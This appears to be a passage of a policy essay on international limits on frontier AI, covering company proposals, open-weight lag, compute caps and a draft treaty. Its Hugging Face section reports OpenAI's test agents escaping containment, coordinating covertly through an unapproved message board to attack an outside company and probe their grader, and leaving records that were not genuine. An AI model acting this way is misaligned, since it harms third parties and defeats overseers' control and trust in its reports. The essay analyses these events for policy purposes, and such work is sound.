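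Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that voluntary promises are not enough, because the public is at risk if even one company backs out. That argument also applies to a Chinese company outside the American rules, which could create the same risk. Amodei relies on export controls to keep such a company behind, so his plan depends on how well those controls work.

Amodei does not want AI development to stop. He writes that pausing it would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts this with the position of Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Their ban is stricter than anything Amodei proposes, but it would also be an American law.

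A developer that asks for regulation may also expect to profit from it. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and they rose about 9% on the day the essay came out. But the company has also accepted some delay without a law requiring it. It postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well it does what its developers intend). Amodei concedes that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

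### OpenAI's cap on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published "People must remain in control of the future". They propose a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

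The first of these principles covers more than the usual worry about AI that disobeys. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* includes their warning that even a "perfectly aligned" system might be beyond human control if it were also vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, a limit is always needed, though better alignment can justify raising it.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence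 Control Question* (2026), and has decided to publish its progress on the measure despite the commercial sensitivity.

This could be the measure missing from OpenAI's 2023 proposal, but it has serious weaknesses. The score depends on which text the model has to predict, so two companies can compare results only if they use the same text and divide it the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who made the case for shared measures a week earlier, admits that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and that it misses the gains a model makes by writing out its reasoning before it answers. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its systems more capable by letting them reason for longer. Faisal also points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

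A perplexity score also does not measure how a model compares with people, which is what the proposed cap is about. Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), he and Brockman do not think the laboratories should decide this alone.

However, they do not say who else should. Their essay gives no number for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement, and Faisal notes that it does not mention governments. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority that could inspect any large effort, but in November 2026, with much more capable systems in their own laboratories, they asked companies to agree on standards.

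The essay contains a good argument for verification. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company in that position has less reason to pause again unless it can see that others are doing the same. The United States and China face the same difficulty, made worse because no government has authority over both.

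### Limits now, or the means to impose them later

The table sets the calls side by side.

| Call | Who made it | What it would limit | Who would check | Would leading states be inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of AI* (2021) | Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher | Competition in AI between major powers | Not specified | Not specified |
| IAEA for superintelligence (May 2023) | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Efforts above a capability or compute threshold | An international authority | Yes, as worded |
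| UN support for an AI agency (2023) | Guterres | For member states to decide | An agency modelled on the IAEA | Left open |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | More than 200 public figures | Uses and abilities that governments agree to forbid | For governments to decide | Companies covered, no inspectorate named |
| The Elders' declaration (March 2026) | 16 former leaders, researchers and others | Nothing specific | Nobody named | No |
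| "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | Amodei | The pace of frontier development | Independent evaluators inside companies | Companies only |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) | Amodei | Training, use and self-improvement of frontier models | US agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | American companies, under American law |
| "People must remain in control of the future" (November 2026) | Altman and Brockman | How far AI surpasses people, and progress without safeguards | Not specified | No |

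Only the red-lines call and Amodei's November principles ask governments to impose limits now. The red-lines call seeks international limits but does not specify them. Amodei's principles are much more precise, but the limits would be national.

OpenAI's proposals would mainly make it possible to impose limits later. In 2023 its founders wanted to start with voluntary steps and tracking computing power. In 2026 Altman and Brockman wanted to start with a common measure and better ways to monitor what models are doing, and to set a cap on intelligence only after society had decided where it should be. Amodei's September essay also mostly belongs with these proposals, because evaluators inside a company can discover what it is doing without the power to stop it.

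There is a reasonable case for building the means to verify limits before setting them. Nobody can enforce a limit on something that nobody can measure, and developers will find ways around a badly set threshold. But a developer can support preparations for years without giving up anything it wants to build, and preparations are of little use to a rival government unless it can check the results for itself. Of all these calls, only OpenAI's from 2023 and Guterres's involve an international inspectorate, and only OpenAI's would clearly send inspectors to the leading states.

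## Why might stopping the spread of advanced AI not be enough?

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why keeping advanced AI from spreading beyond the leading nations might not be enough. Those nations may be unable to keep the technology to themselves, and even if they can, they may cause a disaster while developing it. Inspections of their own data centres, in places such as Virginia and Guizhou, may therefore be needed too.

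### The argument from spread

The argument that AI will escape from any small group of states has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making an advanced model takes a very large data centre, but running a finished one takes far less hardware.
2. A finished model is a file. People can copy it, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. Sooner or later, people outside the leading group will therefore run models as dangerous as those the leaders have made, whatever the leaders do.
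4. An NPT-style regime will then fail unless it comes with extensive monitoring or very tight control of hardware. It is safer to stop a dangerous model before anyone makes it, which means limiting the leaders.

The premise about hardware is well supported. According to *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the world's best models within a year. Using a model is also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 at advertised prices with two of Anthropic's models, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. But downloading a model does not give a country the data centres to run thousands of copies at once, so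 it has less than the leaders have.

The third premise depends on how quickly models spread. The best evidence comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI made such a comparison in *How far behind are open models*, and AISI and the developers of an AI benchmark called WeirdML have also made comparisons.

| Estimate | Tests | How far open-weight models lag |
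|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined in one index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 9 benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 8 benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
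| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

For its general estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Epoch's rule favors open models because it recalculates the scores many times with resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher actual score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

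Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may still be too low. Developers can train a model for tests whose questions are public, and open-weight models tend to do worse when the questions are private. *How far behind are open models* found nearly twice the lag on private tests. Those tests may overstate the lag somewhat, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly.

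AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. But no one was defending the simulated networks, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose abilities jumped in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 to be "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both results can be right, because a model only a few months behind can still be much weaker when the best models are improving fast. Epoch's October estimate of the cybersecurity lag is longer than AISI's for short tasks, but the two used different tests, so the difference is not evidence that the gap has widened.

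A lag of four to ten months matters because open-weight models are no longer harmless. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. AISI points out that once a developer releases such a model, other people can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. Lawfare reads a recent warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful offensive AI to benign users.

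### Spread by choice and spread by accident

None of these figures shows whether AI will spread *whatever the leaders do*. Z.ai and Moonshot choose to publish their models, and both are based in China, a leading nation that NPT+ would include. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier rather than reduced attacks, since Chinese laboratories now lead in open-weight release. This is a good argument against one leading nation restricting AI alone, but a weaker one against the United States and China agreeing that neither will let its companies publish dangerous models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, even American policy leaves a gap, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models reportedly does not cover open ones.

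If both governments did stop publication, spread would depend on thieves and on other countries developing models of their own. The lag of open-weight models says little about theft. Independent development is getting easier, because the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling: Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computation that went into OpenAI's GPT-5, but it scored only two points lower when it came out less than six months later. (Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.)

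Limits on advanced AI could also become harder to verify. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on superintelligence, warns in Persuasion that within a few years the resources needed to build it could become too small to monitor. If that happens, inspectors will miss violations of a cap just as customs officers miss smuggled chips. The risk of AI spreading is therefore a reason for verifiable limits only while models are easy to copy but hard to build in secret. Miotti concludes that governments must act before that period ends. A sceptic could reply that limits would only delay superintelligence, though the delay may be worthwhile.

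### The argument from development

The other argument would hold even if no model ever left the leading nations:

1. Some of the worst dangers arise while a developer is training and testing a model.
2. Non-proliferation reduces the number of developers, but it leaves the remaining ones free to work as they like.
3. The remaining developers compete, and competition rewards those who cut corners.
4. A small group can therefore still cause a disaster, and if the risk is not falling, only limits on development will address it.

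Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the risks of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which come from changes in the wider environment, such as growing competition. Non-proliferation mainly reduces misuse, by keeping AI away from people who would use it to do harm. The argument from development is about accidents and the competition that makes them more likely. After OpenAI's success with ChatGPT, for example, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in developing language models. An NPT-style regime would not restrict developers like Google.

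### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) ORF Middle East calls the break-in the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company's defences during a laboratory's own evaluation. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a more capable model.

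OpenAI and two independent organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the independent organisations was METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Its investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents had coordinated an attack lasting several days through a message board that OpenAI had not approved (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have done so to understand the program that scored their test. About 7% of the transcripts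 that METR examined were not genuine, so the agents' records are an imperfect guide to what they did.

The incident is strong evidence that developing AI is dangerous in itself. The agents belonged to OpenAI, a leading American company, and were taking part in an internal test. An NPT-style regime would have allowed everything OpenAI was doing.

The attack is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. It does not show that competition was to blame, because a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake. A cap on the size of training runs would not have helped, because OpenAI had already trained the models. Better containment might have helped, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment with their current systems, and that researchers do not expect security controls alone to be enough as agents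 improve. If the researchers are right, a useful limit would have to cover what developers test and under what conditions, as well as how much computing power they use.

The incident also shows a drawback of keeping AI within a small group. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. A few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at cybersecurity, and ORF Middle East objects that whoever draws up such a list cannot know who will be attacked next. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

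### AI systems that do AI research

AI development would become more dangerous if AI systems took over building their successors. A better system might speed up the research that produces the next one, leaving developers less time to find the faults in each model before the next arrived. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow this loop.

The sign of self-sustaining acceleration is a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so fast progress alone does not mean that this loop has taken hold. Suppose that some ability doubles every seven months. After 35 months it has doubled five times and is 32 times as great. If each doubling instead took 20% less time than the one before (7 months, then 5.6, then about 4.5), an endless series of doublings would take a total of 7 ÷ 0.2, or 35 months. In practice, something such as a shortage of chips would interrupt the series first.

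Public evidence so far does not show a change in the pace of AI progress. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, but a single rate for each field cannot show whether the pace is changing. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much that automation will speed up gains in AI's capabilities or how severe the risks will be.

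Epoch's index allows a rough check. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0. GPT-5.2 Pro, from that December, scores 154.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4. Scores rose by 4.2 points in the first four months or so and by 5.2 in the next four. The later gain is slightly larger, but each score has a margin of error of several points, so these figures are compatible with steady progress.

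But the scores stop in spring 2026 and cover only models that OpenAI let others test. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information about automated research stays inside the companies, and that progress could accelerate with little warning. They want governments to decide in advance what level of automation would be too risky. If a company passed that level, governments would press it to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. But they are not certain that slowing development this way would do more good than harm.

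### Do the incentives to take risks level off?

The case for limits depends on how much a leading developer gains from its next risky step. Suppose a step has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000 units of damage. The expected loss is 10, so a developer that counts all the damage goes ahead if it gains more than 10. If nine-tenths of the damage would fall on other people and the developer ignores that part, it goes ahead for any gain above 1.

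The value of an extra nuclear warhead eventually levelled off, and non-proliferation helped keep it low. If more countries had acquired the bomb, the United States and Russia might have wanted more warheads to counter them.

The value of more powerful AI systems may not level off in the same way. Better systems also earn money, so states and companies have a reason to keep improving them even after they feel secure. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the incentive could persist if each advance made a first strike more rewarding, or merely made political predictions more accurate. Automated research could strengthen the incentive, since each new system would help build the next. Non-proliferation would then only delay a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare continued development to drawing balls from an urn until somebody draws the black one.

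Nobody has measured this incentive directly, but developers' behaviour in 2026 gives a hint of it. Even when OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed some of their work, neither concluded that it had no further use for a more capable model.

### Would caps prolong the race?

The main objection to limits, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also raise, is that limits could make the race more dangerous. AI is expensive to develop and cheap to use, so the developer with the most customers can spend the most on its next model. If AI also helps to improve AI, the leader may pull so far ahead that its rivals give up. The leader would then have less reason to cut corners, and the risk of accidents would fall without a treaty.

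A cap would interrupt this by holding back the leader while the others caught up. Suppose a cap takes effect when the two closest rivals are four and ten months behind. If they keep up their pace, all three developers will reach the cap within ten months, and each could then take the lead by cheating for a few weeks. Without the cap, the rivals would first have had to close those gaps. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, limits would maximise the number of competitors on the verge of a breakthrough, and so the chance that one of them cheats or abandons its safety precautions. Caps could also prevent one developer's lead from growing into an International Monopoly.

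Some American proposals rely on a similar idea. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China so that it has more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. Amodei defends export controls for much the same reasons.

A developer may keep racing even after it has taken the lead. It knows less about its rivals' progress than its own, so it may fear that they are closer than they look. It may also want an advantage large enough to dictate terms to everyone else. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly that way, but Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to assume that the first developer of a comparably powerful AI would show the same restraint.

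The lead may also be short. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, so their lag is a rough guide to the American lead. For the period since mid-2024, *How far behind are open models* got nearly the same results when it counted only Chinese models. If the lead is four to ten months, the leader can delay by at most that much before its rivals catch up, and a single 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes would use up a large part of it. Leaders can also overestimate their lead. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States.

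It is unclear whether the lead in AI is growing. AISI found that the gap was narrowing in cybersecurity, whereas *How far behind are open models* found that the general gap had grown since January 2025. If the gap kept widening, the objection to caps would be stronger. But if automated research were widening it, each further step would also be worth more to the leader, which would then have more reason to take risks. Its rivals would also have more reason to take risks to catch up before the gap became too wide to close.

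## What exactly would be limited?

A cap on training runs would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, so negotiators may want to limit other things instead or as well. They could cap the chips a country holds, forbid certain kinds of research, set a ceiling on what models can do, or restrict how much AI research AI systems do themselves. The things inspectors can see most easily tend to be the least directly related to the danger.

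| What the treaty limits | What an inspector could observe | What the limit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which chips are running, how they are connected, for how long, and the training code | Better algorithms, and models that gain ability by reasoning for longer |
| Chip stocks | Buildings, power use, sales records and serial numbers | Permitted chips doing a forbidden job |
| Research activities | Publications, researchers' jobs and the methods used in declared training runs | A few people finding a better method on ordinary computers |
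| Model capabilities | Test results from a finished or partly trained model | Abilities that nobody thought to test for |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Company records of who did the work, and how much computing power went to AI researchers | A dangerous model that people built in the usual way |

A ceiling on capabilities, such as the cap on intelligence OpenAI proposed in November, would target the danger most directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives examples of what it could forbid, such as an AI system that can copy itself without help, do a large fraction of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has a definition of these abilities that developers could not game, and states would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to ban.

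Limits on capabilities are also hard to apply before a model is trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, the developer already has it. A model that passes may not stay harmless if someone discovers a way of prompting it that makes it much more capable. Their proposed agreement therefore limits computation, as the best available substitute.

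The share of AI research done by AI is harder still to measure because it has no agreed unit. Forecasters usually divide AI research into writing software and deciding which experiments are worth running, according to the Institute for Progress's August 2026 report, which is the full version of the recommendations by Fist and colleagues. If AI writes nearly all the code at a company while people choose every experiment, one inspector could call the research 95% automated and another could call it half automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind counts models that can speed up AI progress as a risk in themselves, because they could help someone obtain other powerful models unsafely. But a high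 share might not be dangerous, since the Institute for Progress accepts that full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that the AI strategies the United States and China published in July 2025 both wrongly treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and says countries are really competing over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to counting AI systems like missiles, but most proposals for limits start with chips and chip factories, which inspectors can count.

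### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed draft agreement so far comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would limit all three of training compute, chips and research to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day.

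| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Declared in advance, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |
| Connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

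These limits are low. The data centre with 10,000 chips from the earlier example would pass 10²² FLOP after about 42 minutes and 10²⁴ on its third day. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴. They set the cap below the compute used for frontier models at the time because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because they expected algorithms to improve before any treaty took effect.

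For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show officials all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the US and Chinese governments would have to be at the site, and either side could refuse permission, even for a run in the other's country. If the model developed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause. This makes the draft a strong form of International Verification, although the two leading nations would hold most of the power.

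The rule on chips supports the rule on training. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with too few chips to declare would need about two years to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, though some with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

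The research rules are the most unusual part. The draft restricts work on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many places, beyond the reach of monitoring
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden kind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They concede that a small group pursuing a different approach to AI on common hardware would be much harder to notice.

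Much would stay legal. People could keep using existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips, perhaps up to a yearly limit. Researchers could build AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed even the 10²⁴ limit.

The freedom to use existing models is now the most outdated provision. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem to bring superintelligence much closer. They warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments will have to control the use of models as well as training, which is more invasive. A year later, the Institute for Progress described an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance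 by 97%. Two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time, five to seven days. The experiment covered only one problem and Anthropic ran it itself, but a treaty signed now could not safely assume that a data centre is harmless just because it isn't training models.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A compute threshold is a stand-in for capability, and it weakens over time because developers need less computation each year to train an equally capable model. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, matching a model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C* ÷ *rᵗ* FLOP after *t* years. The table shows how this amount would fall, starting from a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

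| Years from now | Needs fall 3 times a year | Needs fall 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

After a little over two years at the slower rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model without exceeding a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. At the faster rate, this would be possible after about 15 months. After five years at the faster rate, a training run that matched the model would no longer need approval under the draft, and 16 H100s could finish it in a day.

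The lower rate is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues use. The higher rate is double that, to show how much depends on the rate. If negotiators planned for a rate of 3 and the actual rate was 6, they would be wrong by a factor of 4 after two years and 32 after five.

Progress also comes in sudden jumps that a yearly average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 at once, which is nearly two years' progress at the average rate. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 suggests an even faster change, but it relies on a speculative figure. No rate is reliable enough to use as a timetable in a treaty.

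Officials could keep lowering the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body could do this immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Lower thresholds would affect more people. If the limit on undeclared chips had to fall by two-thirds each year, within three years it would drop from 16 H100s to less than one. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

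This is their main reason for restricting research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". Without those restrictions, the cap would slow development only for a while. Restricting research might make the treaty last longer, but governments would have to police ideas as well as machines.

Developers can get around a compute threshold with better algorithms or by letting a model reason for longer, which takes no new training run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore defends monitoring training compute in the near term, but not treating it as a permanent measure of capability.

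### Warnings and speed limits

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a milder agreement between the United States and China. Before starting any training run above a set size, each country would declare it and let the other monitor it. A run would break the agreement only if the developer failed to declare it or refused monitoring, so both countries could keep building larger models. To check a declaration, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and information about the training work.

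Each side would give up only the chance to surprise the other with a more capable model. Governments might accept this more readily than a cap, and Scher and colleagues include advance notice of major training runs in the second of six stages leading to their own treaty. But Daley points out that if monitors discover a run after the developer has finished and copied the model, their report comes too late to serve as a warning. The agreement also wouldn't stop a dangerous run that both sides knew about. Daley adds that a country expecting a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

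The Institute for Progress proposes a different kind of limit in response to a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. The institute thinks "pace" is vague and defines it by the thresholds that Fist and colleagues want governments to set for risky automated research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into making AI safer, protecting society against its effects, or spreading the benefits of existing models.

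The institute worries that jumps like the one in Claude Mythos's cyber abilities might start to come every week or every day. A rule that prevented this could still let AI progress much faster than it does today. But the proposal contains no thresholds yet, so an inspector would have nothing to check. The institute wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and the American and Chinese governments to develop joint guidelines through their dialogue on AI.

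AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing by the date on which anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a chosen level of capability. It suggests starting with American rules and trying to extend them to other countries. The aim is clear, but regulators would still have to control something they can see before the model exists, which means limiting chips, training runs or research.

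### What limits would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft, the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. According to the Institute for Progress, slowing AI in general would mean giving up faster economic growth, new technologies and perhaps cures for diseases.

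One reply is that many of the benefits do not need more powerful general-purpose models. Most firms and hospitals could do more with the models they already have, and the draft lets developers build specialised models. A program like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would probably qualify. The reply is weaker for general assistants that help scientists read, plan experiments and write code. Scientists could keep using the current versions, but would lose whatever better ones might have helped them discover.

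Scher and colleagues rely mostly on the size of the danger. They say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. But in a 2023 survey they cite of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower chance. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% may still want limits, but perhaps not a halt that could last for decades.

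Some people hope for a much shorter halt because AI systems could work out how to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough to do this, and that more capable ones would be dangerous to build before the problem was solved. They also argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model.

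Another drawback is that a government that tracks chips, monitors training and interviews researchers could use the same powers to repress people. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. Anyone who doubts either would be accepting a definite harm from surveillance to prevent a speculative tyranny.

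### How a limit ends

Limits on AI mean giving up some of its benefits, so most proposals assume that the limits will one day be loosened or lifted. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examines how states could agree on when to do this. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement to cap training compute, while some less advanced countries have not. States would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions.

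Finke thinks a good condition has four properties. It should be accurate, so that states meet it only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. It should leave states enough sovereignty to change their minds. Everyone should be able to verify whether states have met it, and earlier treaties should offer a successful precedent. Finke suggests weighting these properties in that order and rates seven possible arrangements.

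| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
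| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that states specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one person's judgements, and not all of them are firm. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. But the main pattern is plausible: the condition that best tracks the danger is harder to verify than a calendar date.

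"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. States could ask a council of experts whether it had improved enough to loosen the limits, but the council might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the governments it advised. They could use a technical test instead, but a good result might lead them to loosen the limits too early. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

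An absence of incidents under the cap is also a poor guide to whether to lift it, because developers would then build different models from the ones that had caused no harm. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If states could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives negotiators time to learn but postpones the hardest question, which is when to loosen the cap. A state that wanted to resume development could block every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. Companies that expected it to lapse could spend the five years preparing to develop AI rapidly afterwards.

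Without limits on research, a fixed compute cap could also weaken substantially over five years. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the agreement would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is 243 times larger.

Scher and colleagues set no end date. They suggest waiting until safety researchers have a years-long record of solving such problems, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring are in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it arrives, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

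The two treaty designs also differ on what a country may take with it when it leaves early. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Finke would ask for only four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. The shorter notice would let signatories respond if an outsider began to catch up, but it would also let a leading nation leave with all its data centres intact and give its rival only four months to prepare.

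## How would compliance be checked, and would the checks be good enough?

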